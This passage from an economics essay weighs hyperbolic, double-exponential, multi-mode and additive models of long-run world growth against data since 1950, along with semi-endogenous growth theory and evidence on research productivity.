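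The preferred version of Hanson's model overestimates recent growth. In that version, industry overtakes the old mode in 2020, when the growth rate should be halfway between the two modes' rates, or between 5% and 6% a year. Growth should then keep rising towards 11.6%. GWP growth since 2000 has averaged less than 4%. The four-exponential version implies about 4.7% a year, which is closer but still too high. The four-exponential version also did better when Hanson tested both on data that stopped in 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the 37-fold growth in his data, while the preferred version predicted 22-fold.

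In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson argues that the change from foraging to farming should have been about as smooth as the change from farming to industry, with growth rising gradually from around 100,000 years ago. As evidence, he cites stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, but a continuous growth curve would also predict gradual change.

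### Is another jump likely?

Two past jumps give some reason to expect a third. Garfinkel thinks that someone who fully accepted Hanson's account should put the chance of at least one more above 50%. But that estimate covers any time in the future, and forecasts for this century depend on how we count.

Two jumps in roughly 10,000 years suggest about a 2% chance of another jump per century. The chance is far higher if jumps depend on how much the economy has grown. In Hanson's preferred model, output has doubled about 26 times since foraging began, so there has been one jump for every 13 doublings. At 3.5% growth, output doubles five times in a century, which gives about a one in three chance of a jump. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both are based on only two events. Christiano prefers to count in doublings, arguing that acceleration has tended to come sooner when growth was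 already faster.

Counting in doublings makes most sense if a larger economy makes new modes possible. Hanson suggests that a mode may need an economy of a minimum size, or that the number of chances to discover one may rise with size. Growth would then come in steps whose timing still depends on scale. In rich countries, wages make up about two thirds of all income, while farming, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of the economy. Hanson therefore argues that only something that replaces or greatly improves human labour, such as machines with human-level intelligence, could affect enough of the economy to start a new mode.

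### One curve or several?

The best argument for a single curve is Christiano's point that it is simpler. A hyperbola needs only three numbers, whereas each version of Hanson's model needs eight. Roodman plotted world output on scales that turn a hyperbola into a straight line and found that the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrank to "gentle undulations", but scales like these make even very large departures from the line look small.

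But the single curve doesn't fit either the surge of the nineteenth century or the slower growth since about 1960. A curve that rises continuously can't easily produce a surge followed by a long steady stretch, while separate growth modes can. Random shocks can explain some of this mismatch, but the theory becomes less useful for predicting the next century as it relies more on shocks to explain the two best-measured ones.

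Roodman's main objection to Hanson's formula is that it has no theory behind it. Taken literally, the formula means that industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors and took two million years to become noticeable. Traced back from 1903 at one doubling every 15 years, the industrial mode was about 10^38 times smaller in 1 CE, far less than one person's work. Roodman also points out that a series of ever faster modes leads to infinity just as a hyperbola does. If each mode lasts for eight doublings and the next begins with a doubling time of two weeks, that mode will end in four months, and the one after it in less than a day. Anyone who prefers separate modes because infinite growth is absurd must therefore explain why the series ends.

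Some recent work suggests that both sides are wrong about how growth behaves between the jumps. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 2 points every year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. The yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so on this account industrial capitalism has had at least two steps, and percentage growth fell between them. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts also fit the additive pattern better than the exponential one. If growth is additive, even steady percentage growth at the frontier requires an occasional new step.

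## Do the decades since 1950 fit a hyperbolic or double-exponential curve?

The best test of a growth curve is what happens after someone draws it, and the oldest forecast in this debate has now run its full course. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an equation for world population in the journal *Science*. They reasoned that people can communicate and work together, as fruit flies in a bottle cannot, so a larger population might protect its members better and grow faster instead of running short of food. They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years and got

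N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

Here N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until N becomes infinite. Because the exponent is almost 1, population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The scale effect, B, is about 1.01, nearly twice Roodman's later estimate for output. The typical error was only about 7%.

The fitted date was late 2026, give or take five and a half years. Von Foerster chose the day, 13 November, because it was his birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). He also did not expect the population to become infinite, according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960). But when critics called the paper "ridiculous", he and his colleagues defended the mathematics seriously, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

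The table compares their curve with the actual population. The actual figures up to 1999 come from Johansen and Sornette (2001), *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and the last from DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

| Year | On the curve, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
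| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2026 | 205 (in January) | 8.3 |

For about thirty years, the hyperbolic equation predicted world population better than the experts did. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) discusses a 2026 essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that standard projections repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, while the hyperbola came closer. As late as 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population fell behind the curve in about 1993.

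The growth rate had fallen below the curve's rate much earlier. On the curve, growth was 1.7% a year in 1968 and 2.1% by 1980. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in about 1968 (some sources say a few years earlier) and then fell, so it was below the curve's rate by 1980 at the latest. The population stayed above the curve for more than another decade because it had built up a lead. Judged by population size alone, the forecast would have seemed on track long after the acceleration had ended.

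Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. Someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend of early farming would have made a similar mistake, predicting today's population by the year 1000. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objects that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected people to bring their numbers under control. The original paper supports Rocha on this, since it ends by calling for the birth rate to fall by about half, which it since has. But von Foerster's intent doesn't affect the test. The curve fitted two thousand years of estimates and did well for three more decades, but still failed to predict what came next.

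### Did output leave its path too?

If output follows a hyperbola, the time it takes to double is a fixed share of the time left before the date when it would become infinite, about 32% if B is 0.55. Doubling times plotted against the years left, with logarithmic scales on both axes, should fall on a straight line. For most of history, doubling times based on estimates of GWP lie fairly close to such a line, with the infinite date in the early twenty-first century. From around 1960, the doubling times stop shrinking.

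Maddison's growth rates give a similar result. At its 1820–70 growth rate, GWP would have taken 77 years to double. The doubling time fell to less than 15 years in 1950–73, then rose to 23 years in 1973–2001 and was 19 years in 2000–2019.

How sharp the break looks on such a chart depends on the end date. If we count the years left before 2020, the latest points are far apart and the break is obvious. With an end date of 2050 or 2100, the same points bunch together and a straight line passes close to almost all of them. The break still appears if we plot doubling times against the size of the economy, which doesn't require an end date.

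### How fast should the economy be growing now?

On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate at any date is 1/(B × years left until the curve becomes infinite), where B is the scale effect. The next table uses Roodman's preferred B of 0.55 and his median date of 2047. The actual rates are averages for the periods shown, except the last, which is the IMF's forecast.

| Year | Years left | Growth on the curve, % a year | Actual GWP growth, % a year |
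|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 97 | 1.9 | 4.9 (1950–73) |
| 1973 | 74 | 2.5 | 3.1 (1973–2001) |
| 2000 | 47 | 3.9 | 3.7 (2000–2019) |
| 2019 | 28 | 6.5 | 3.7 (2000–2019) |
| 2026 | 21 | 8.7 | 3.1 |

The curve's growth rate more than quadruples between 1950 and 2026. Actual growth was far above that rate in the 1950s and 1960s, close to it towards the end of the century, and is now little more than a third of it.

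As with population, the total is misleading. GWP became roughly 14 times larger between 1950 and 2019, compared with less than 10 times on the curve, but it is growing too slowly to stay on a hyperbola. On the curve, output would be 69% higher in 2026 than in 2019. Even if actual output had grown by 3.5% every year over that period, with no pandemic, it would be only 27% higher.

This calculation simplifies Roodman's model by leaving out depreciation and random shocks. Depreciation hardly matters at today's growth rates, since he puts it at about 0.004% a year when he uses the full series. Shocks matter more, because they can hold growth below the model's path for years, but growth has now been below that path for most of a quarter of a century. Roodman's other versions don't fit recent growth much better. Among those for GWP, the one in which it becomes infinite latest, in 2060, has a B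 of 0.52 and implies growth of 5.7% in 2026.

On a true hyperbola, the projected date of infinite output stays fixed, but fitting a hyperbola to growth since 1950 means repeatedly moving that date later. With B at 0.55, the 1950–73 growth rate implied a date of about 1999, the 1973–2001 rate implied 2046, the 2000–2019 rate implied 2059, and growth of 3.5% in 2025 implies 2077. When growth is steady, the remaining wait stays the same, so the date moves one year later with each year that passes.

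Another option is a smaller scale effect. If the growth rate is g1 when output is y1, and g2 when output is y2, then

B = log(g2/g1) / log(y2/y1)

The next table applies this formula to growth in each of Maddison's periods and in 2000–2019, using output at the midpoint of each period.

| Starting period | GWP growth, % a year | Increase in output by 2000–2019 | Implied B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–70 | 0.9 | 57-fold | 0.35 |
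| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 29-fold | 0.17 |
| 1913–50 | 1.8 | 13-fold | 0.28 |
| 1950–73 | 4.9 | 5.5-fold | −0.16 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1 | 2.1-fold | 0.24 |

Every starting period gives a B below 0.55, and the post-war boom gives a negative B. These estimates are rough, since each is based on only two growth rates and the first depends on poor data for 1820, but they still matter for the forecast. With a B of 0.35 and growth of 3.5% in 2025, growth would not become explosive until about 2097. With a B of 0.17, it would take well over a century. The positive value since 1973 also owes a lot to China and India, whose catch-up growth raised the world average while growth at the frontier slowed.

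### Roodman's check on his own model

Roodman also tested his model in a way that allows for chance. For each date, he fitted the model to earlier figures only, simulated thousands of possible paths to that date, and found where actual GWP ranked among them. If the model were right, these rankings would be spread evenly from bottom to top, with no pattern from one date to the next.

The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were unexpectedly high. Coefficient Giving reports that each ranked above 90% of the simulated paths, even though the model had already been fitted to the earlier surprises when it simulated the later dates. When Roodman instead fitted the model to the whole record, the ranking fell with every observation from 1960 to 2019. If those seven observations were independent, the chance of such an unbroken fall would be about 1 in 5,000. That figure overstates the evidence, because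 Roodman noticed the pattern after seeing the results, but the fall would still be a strange coincidence.

The versions with yearly figures after 1950 fail the formal tests for an even spread and for independence. The preferred version, with one figure per decade, passes the test for an even spread, though Roodman suspects this may be only because it has fewer observations.

His model looks much better when the simulations start in 10,000 BCE. Actual GWP then stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. But the simulated paths take off thousands of years apart, so staying near the middle of them is a weak test of how well the model describes the last seventy years.

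Roodman thinks the steady growth of the past two centuries could be a temporary departure from the long trend of acceleration, or the start of a change to growth slower than exponential, and that it is hard to rule out either. He adds that theory explains acceleration more easily than a constant growth rate. This is a fair criticism of growth theory, but it gives no reason to think that acceleration will resume soon.

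### The forecast of 2052

Johansen and Sornette, two physicists, fitted hyperbolic curves to population and GWP up to about 2000, and to stock market indices, one of which went back to 1790. Their simplest fit to population reached infinity in 2078, and those to two American stock indices did so in 2067 and 2068. They considered such dates unreliable because the data fluctuate so much. They then added oscillations that become more frequent as the date of infinity approaches, and settled on 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and the economy.

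The two physicists treat the shared date as evidence that population and output are parts of one process. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they took their GWP figures from DeLong, who had estimated ancient incomes from population growth. They also acknowledge that the oscillations make a good fit easier.

Later data count against the curve. Their simplest fit implies that population would more than double between 1999 and 2026, but it rose by 38%. Their economic curve has a different form from Roodman's, but with his scale effect, GWP would have to grow by about 5% in 2026 even if it became infinite only in 2062, the latest date in their range.

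Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked, in 1970 by their figures. They argued that no real quantity becomes infinite, so growth must fall below the curve before the date when the curve does. The peak came about 80 years before that date, which is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, and they suggested that the change to a "new regime" had begun. That suggestion has held up better than the date. It also makes the theory very hard to refute, since they could count faster growth as support for the curve and slower growth as the expected departure from it. Such a slowdown doesn't support forecasts of explosive growth, because it came when GWP was growing by about 5% a year.

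### Does a double-exponential curve fit better?

Double-exponential growth accelerates more gently, and one of the early models of population and technology produces it. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee proposed a model that Roodman summarises in two equations of this form:

growth rate of population = a·log P + b·log A + c

growth rate of technology = d·log P + e·log A + f

P is population, A is technology and the other letters are constants. More people speed up technology, and better technology raises income, which lets population grow. But growth depends on the logarithms of P and A, which rise far more slowly than P and A, so neither ever becomes infinite. Kremer kept Lee's main ideas but replaced the logarithms with powers, so P and A again become infinite at a finite date. The reasons for expecting acceleration are much the same in both models, so we can't use them to choose which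 curve to extrapolate.

Lee also let advanced technology reduce population growth, which could explain why birth rates have fallen since the 1950s. This makes his model more realistic but harder to test with output alone. Kremer tested his own version and, according to Roodman, was the first to test a model of this kind with formal statistics.

The simplest double exponential is easier to check. Its growth rate rises by a constant percentage each year, which must be about 0.86% to take GWP growth from 0.9% in 1820–70 to 3.7% in 2000–2019. The table compares this curve with the hyperbola that ends in 2047.

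| % a year | Actual GWP growth | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–70 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1913–50 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1950–73 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

The double exponential matches growth in the first period and in 2000–2019 because it is fitted to those two rates. It misses the post-war boom by as much as the hyperbola does, and growth has not risen since 2000 as the curve predicts. But in 2025 the curve is off by less than one percentage point, compared with almost five for the hyperbola. World output since 1820 is therefore roughly compatible with a slow double exponential. If growth continued along that curve, it would pass 30% a year in about 2250.

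Even this slow curve does not fit the frontier economy, the United States. If the growth rate of American income per person had itself grown by 0.86% a year from its 1870–1913 level of 1.8%, it would have averaged about 4.1% in 1973–2001. It actually averaged 1.9% in that period and 0.9% in 2000–2016. Growth did accelerate from 1.3% in 1820–70 to 1.9% in 1973–2001, but at that pace the growth rate doubles only about every 260 years. The faster rise in GWP growth came largely from population growth and from poorer countries catching up. Extending the world curve therefore assumes that both will keep adding more and more to growth, but population growth is already falling and catch-up has a limit.

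### Why faster computing need not mean faster growth

The best-known claim that progress is double-exponential comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argued in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. He applied this to technology in general, but his main evidence was that the computing power a dollar could buy had doubled at ever shorter intervals during the twentieth century.

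Even if Kurzweil was right about computing, GDP need not follow the same curve. An industry adds to economic growth roughly in proportion to its share of spending. Suppose computing makes up 3% of the economy and its output, adjusted for quality, grows by 20% a year. It contributes 0.6 percentage points to GDP growth. If its growth doubles to 40% and its share of spending stays the same, it contributes 1.2 points. But if falling prices halve that share, the contribution is still only 0.6 points.

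Computing power is also an input. People pay for what they can do with a computer, and a processor that is a thousand times faster doesn't make a spreadsheet a thousand times more useful. And as Coefficient Giving points out, it costs more and more to keep up with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.

In the United States, computers improved very rapidly during the decades of slow growth after 1973, then raised productivity growth for only about ten years. Kurzweil's curve could describe computing correctly in all those years and still be of little use for predicting GDP. The rest of the economy could accelerate with computing only if computers took over a large and growing share of the work people now do.

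### Growth by constant amounts

Philippon's *Additive Growth* finds instead that TFP rises by constant amounts. This corresponds to the hyperbolic equation with B set to −1, so on this account growth in the frontier economies is slower than exponential, whereas Roodman's curve is faster than exponential. Using post-war American figures and longer series for other rich countries, Philippon found that assuming constant amounts predicted TFP years ahead better than assuming constant percentages.

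American income per person is a rough check, although it also depends on capital and hours of work. It grew by 2.5% a year in 1950–73. If the yearly gain in dollars had stayed constant, growth would have fallen to about 1.5% in 1973–2001 and 1.1% in 2000–2016. The actual rates were 1.9% and 0.9%, so a constant dollar gain fits the slowdown better than a constant 2.5% growth rate does.

Over a longer period, the rule works only if the yearly gain sometimes jumps. If the gain had stayed constant, American growth would have fallen from 1.8% a year in 1870–1913 to about 0.6% by the end of the twentieth century. Philippon allows for a jump around 1930, which may be real, since the great inventions of the period were then spreading through the economy. But a rule that permits occasional jumps can fit many different histories and can't predict when the next jump will come.

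Additive growth, in which productivity rises by a constant amount each year, also doesn't explain shorter swings well. Growth in American output per hour rose from 1.5% a year in 1974–94 to 2.8% in 1995–2004, when additive growth would have produced a slight fall. It then dropped to 1.3%, a much bigger decline than constant amounts can explain. Swings of this size make it hard to tell additive growth from growth at a constant percentage. If growth starts at 1.5% a year, productivity after twenty years is less than 4% higher under constant percentages than under constant amounts.

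## Why has growth in the richest economies been so steady?

American income per person grew by about 2% a year from 1870 to the end of the twentieth century, and economists find this steadiness harder to explain than acceleration. A very simple economy shows why. Suppose output depends only on the stock of machines, K, so that output is K^a, and people always invest the same share s of output in more machines. Then

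growth rate of K = s·K^(a−1)

If a is above 1, growth speeds up as machines accumulate, and if a is below 1, growth slows towards zero. Growth stays constant only if a is exactly 1, and nothing in the model explains why a should have that value. Economists call this kind of requirement a knife-edge condition. Davidson cites a proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models needs a knife-edge condition to produce constant exponential growth.

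Growth can look steady for a long time even if a is not exactly 1. If growth starts at 2% a year, then after 150 years it is 2.9% with a at 1.1 and 1.5% with a at 0.9. A century of growth near 2% therefore doesn't show that a was exactly 1. But a must have been close to 1, and that still needs explaining.

Roodman extends the argument to an economy with several inputs. In his model, output depends on technology, capital, population and skills, and people reinvest part of the output in all four. Each input wears out or dies off at a fixed rate. With plausible settings, constant growth almost never occurs, and the inputs either grow faster and faster or shrink away. Roodman ran the model twice from the same starting population, but set the other three inputs 0.3% lower the second time. The economy in the first run barely changed for a very long time and then took off around 1800, while the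 economy in the second declined and never recovered.

The standard textbook model, the Solow-Swan model, produces steady growth only because economists assume that technology and population grow at constant rates. Roodman thinks this builds steady growth into the model instead of explaining it. His own result depends on every input responding to output. Steady growth becomes possible if an important input stops responding, and population is the obvious candidate.

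### When ideas get harder to find

In 1995, after finding that a large rise in research had not sped up the American economy, Charles Jones proposed a theory that could explain why. In semi-endogenous growth theory, lasting growth in income per person requires a growing number of researchers, because ideas get harder to find. In the notation that Ord uses, its central equation is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

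A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, usually at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many people work on the same problems. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows its effect:

growth rate of A = δ·L^λ / A^β

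As technology improves, the bottom of the fraction gets larger, so the same researchers produce slower percentage growth. Growth stays constant only if the top grows as fast as the bottom. If the number of researchers grows at a rate of n, the top grows at λn. If technology grows at a rate of g, the bottom grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/β

Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. The number itself affects only how advanced technology is.

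Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year. Technology then grows by 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years. By that time, each researcher adds only an eighth as much to the growth rate, because 2 cubed is 8. But there are also eight times as many researchers, so growth is still 1%. If the number of researchers had stayed the same, growth would have fallen to 0.5% after 33 years and 0.25% after a century.

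In this theory, unlike in the machine economy, growth returns to its long-run rate after a disturbance. If a research boom raises growth above that rate, technology advances faster, so ideas get harder to find sooner and growth falls back. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calculates that if growth starts at 2% and its long-run rate is 1%, half the gap closes in 14 years when β is 3, but takes 203 years when β is 0.2. Growth falls back for any positive β, so this part of the theory doesn't require β to have an exact value.

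The number of researchers still has to grow at a constant rate, and in the long run only population growth can sustain that. Jones argues that population differs from machines and ideas because people reproduce in proportion to their number, so constant population growth requires only a constant number of surviving children per parent. In his view, better education can't replace population growth. Twenty years of schooling makes a researcher more productive, but only by a fixed amount. For education alone to sustain growth, children whose parents had twice the skills would have to learn twice as much in each hour of school.

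### How the demographic transition changed growth

In the richest countries, the demographic transition broke the loop in which higher output supported more people, who then had more ideas. Davidson dates the break to about 1880, after which families in countries such as Britain, France and the United States had fewer children even though incomes kept rising. Further growth made people richer and better educated but no longer produced proportionally more potential researchers. The rest of the world followed later. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. He also cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that new technology made skills more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in educating each one.

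In Jones's equation, this break can turn accelerating growth into slowing growth. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and better technology feeds more people, as in Kremer's model, so that doubling technology multiplies the population by eight. Each researcher then adds half as much to growth, but there are eight times as many researchers, so growth is four times as fast. After the transition, the same doubling brings no extra researchers, so growth halves.

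The timing fits fairly well. Most of the rise in frontier growth came before 1914, while world population growth kept rising until 1968. The size of the effect is less certain. When ideas are as hard to find as recent American data imply, growth in Kremer's model accelerates only if land accounts for less than about a third of output. In Roodman's model, natural resources account for only a tenth of output, and growth accelerates at any β below about 10, well above the 4 he estimates from recent research data. If he is right about natural resources, falling research productivity alone would not have stopped the acceleration, but the break in the link between output and population could have.

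On its own, the break would have slowed growth. Growth instead held steady as firms and governments kept the number of researchers rising by hiring a growing share of workers for research.

### Is research becoming less productive?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much more research it now takes to sustain growth in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth, research productivity should not change.

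They measured growth in the whole American economy by TFP, decade by decade. To measure research effort, they divided spending on research and development and on creating software, books, music and films by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Dividing by consumer prices would have been misleading, because researchers' pay rises with the rest of the economy, so real spending can grow even when the number of researchers doesn't.

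Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, or by 4.3% a year. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell over the same period, so research productivity, meaning TFP growth per unit of research effort, fell by a factor of 41. Most of this fall came from the rise in research effort, and the slowdown in TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

Research productivity could fall across a whole economy while staying steady for each product. If the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, each product has as many researchers as before and can improve as fast as before. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied individual products too. Their best-known case is Moore's law for computer chips. Research effort, measured by spending at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept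 improving at about the same rate. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year for chips and by about 5% a year for crop yields, with a similar fall for treatments for cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85% of the companies in a separate sample.

Ideas for better chips have become harder to find, but quite slowly. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or more than 20 times in this period, and each doubling needed only about 14% more research effort than the one before. Jones puts β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves, at about 0.2 for chips, compared with 3 for the whole economy and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

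The 18-fold figure depends on whose research is counted. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold. Intel's spending alone rose 347-fold, but in 1971 Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating early research would exaggerate the fall in productivity. But even an 8-fold increase is large, and the blog Nintil mentions a later study that found the same pattern outside the United States.

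Critics also object that Bloom and colleagues define ideas as percentage improvements. An OECD chapter illustrates the objection with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. As yields climbed from about 100 bushels to 150, their growth rate therefore fell from 1.5% a year to 1%. By Bloom's definition, research became less productive, although researchers were adding as much corn each year as before. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. That question is the relevant one for forecasting growth rates. And if β is 3 for the whole economy, even constant yearly gains have become harder to achieve.

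Alston and Pardey (2022) object in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that Bloom and colleagues divide each period's growth by the number of researchers in the same period, although research pays off over many years and old knowledge loses its value. A delay alone would not remove the downward trend in growth per researcher. If research took 20 years to affect growth, the relevant number of researchers would be less than half as large in every period, but it would still have grown by about 4% a year. The loss of old knowledge is a stronger objection, because some of today's research may only make up for such losses, for example when pests overcome a crop's resistance.

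Perhaps ideas are as easy to find as ever but do less for growth. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes a paper that follows American companies' patents over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input have risen, and companies whose patents grow faster still tend to have faster productivity growth. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, since a company can file more of them without inventing more. But if the paper is right, β may partly reflect how well the economy uses ideas, and better policies might lower it. Either way, keeping growth at the same rate has taken far more researchers.

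### Where America's growth came from

Jones finds that population growth explains only a small part of America's growth in income per person since the 1950s, even if long-run growth depends on it. He divides the total, about 2% a year, roughly as follows.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | No, people can't spend their whole lives in school |
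| More people in work | 0.2 | No, the share can't exceed 100% |
| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 | No, the gains end once nothing is misused |
| More workers in research | 0.7 | No, the share can't exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Yes, while the population keeps growing |

The figure for education is fairly simple to check. Americans gained almost a year of schooling per decade during the twentieth century, and economists usually estimate that each extra year raises a worker's output by 5% to 7%. The figure for better use of talent is much less certain. It comes from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, and other evidence suggests that manufacturing came to use resources less efficiently.

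After subtracting the first three sources, Jones has one percentage point left for new ideas. He assumes that λ/β is one third and that the labour force grows by 1% a year, so population growth contributes a third of a point. He attributes the rest to the growing share of workers in research. His value for λ/β is close to an earlier estimate of 0.38, which Fernald and Jones (2014) got in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* by dividing growth of 1.61% a year by growth in research of 4.2%.

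Once the temporary sources run out, growth falls to λn/β. If the population growth rate, n, is 1% a year, income grows by about 0.3% a year and takes more than 200 years to double, instead of 35.

The slowdown may already have begun. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 but by only 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, its annual growth fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between the same periods. Including China and Russia removes most of this slowdown, but some Chinese research has helped China catch up and done little to advance the frontier.

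Population growth may not continue either, since women in high-income countries now have an average of 1.7 children. If the number of researchers shrinks by a constant percentage each year, technology approaches a ceiling. Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year when the number of researchers begins to fall by 1% a year. If λ is 1 and β is 3, technology will never rise more than 59% above its level at that point.

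These limits could still be far away. Fewer than 10 million people do research worldwide, or one or two in every thousand, and women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers women face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century. He thinks more researchers in China, India and other developing countries could add another 0.2 to 0.4 points. He also considers AI that could do researchers' work, which would make growth less dependent on population. Growth would eventually settle at his figure of 0.3% if nothing else changed, but it could stay well above that for decades.

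### Population growth fell, but income growth didn't

American history fits poorly with a theory based on population. As Roodman points out, US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. With λ/β at one third, a fall of that size should eventually have reduced growth in income per person by about 0.7 percentage points. Instead, income per person grew faster in the twentieth century than in the early nineteenth.

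Part of the answer is that ideas cross borders, so Jones, like Kremer, warns against applying the theory to single countries. World population growth fits the record better. On Maddison's figures, world population and American income per person both grew fastest in 1950–73. But this is weak evidence, because most of the extra people lived in poor countries that employed few researchers.

The growing share of workers in research is a better answer for recent decades, because it kept the number of researchers rising quickly while population growth slowed. But most of the fall in American population growth came before 1950, and Bloom and colleagues' figures begin only in the 1930s. The theory may be right for the earlier period, but there is little evidence on how fast research was growing then.

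### Could competition keep growth steady?

Paul Romer (1990) and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (1992) proposed what economists call fully endogenous theories, in which β is zero and a constant number of researchers can sustain growth forever. In Romer's theory, researchers keep inventing new products. In Aghion and Howitt's, they keep improving existing products by a constant percentage, and firms compete to replace one another's products. In both theories, a government could permanently double the growth rate by permanently doubling the number of researchers.

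Competition gives firms a reason to keep innovating, as Baumol also argued. This helps explain why growth hasn't stopped, but not why its rate has stayed the same while research has grown so much. If β were zero and λ were 1, 4.3% annual growth in the number of researchers would have raised the growth rate itself by 4.3% a year, doubling it about every 16 years. Nothing like this double-exponential growth happened in the United States.

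In later versions of the theory, researchers spread out over a growing number of products, so growth depends on the number of researchers per product. Bloom and colleagues studied chips, crops and medicine partly to test this idea, and found that research productivity fell in all three. They admit that their cases may not be representative, but the consistent results count strongly against the theory.

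A 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto produces steady growth without a knife-edge condition. Research in his model has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate. But high returns also attract new firms, which spread research more thinly and enter at just the rate that keeps growth constant. Davidson finds the model only slightly persuasive because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, although many markets have become more concentrated. It also implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms. The model does show that a market could hold growth steady without anyone intending it.

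### Did several trends happen to balance?

America's steady growth may have been partly luck. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) shows that growth can stay constant and above its long-run rate for a time if education and the share of workers in research both rise steadily. But nothing in the paper's theory makes one rise faster when the other slows down.

Galor and David Weil have proposed one mechanism that could return growth to a steady rate, as Davidson explains. In their model, faster growth lowers birth rates, which slows growth again, while slower growth raises birth rates, which speeds growth up. Recent experience doesn't support the claim that slower growth raises birth rates. Growth in the rich countries has slowed since 1973, but their birth rates are now too low to keep their populations from shrinking without immigration.

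There is some direct evidence that luck helped keep growth steady. A rise in hours worked per person happened to offset more than half of the American productivity slowdown after 1973. Growth in Britain and western Europe was much less steady, although they had similar economic systems and could use the same technology.

Such a coincidence is less unlikely than it sounds, because schooling and research both expanded gradually over many decades, so we wouldn't expect growth to change suddenly. With β at about 3, the effects of a temporary research boom would also fade within a few decades. But gradual trends don't explain why American income per person grew about as fast in 1870–1913, when few companies had research laboratories, as in 1973–2001.

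Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains recent steady growth. But he found it hard to find a convincing theory, which made him think it more likely that steady growth is temporary. Roodman also thought this possible. Jones's accounting supports a future slowdown more than renewed acceleration, because most of America's growth since the 1950s came from sources that must eventually run out.

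## Do current data show the start of an acceleration?

If information technology were about to make growth much faster, some economic statistics should change well before growth becomes extraordinary. William Nordhaus, whose model of machines replacing labour produces double-exponential growth, worked out what these early signs would be. In the 2017 version of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, he looked for them in American data and concluded that the singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year, was not near. His data end before the current AI boom, so the tests are worth repeating.

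### What should change first?

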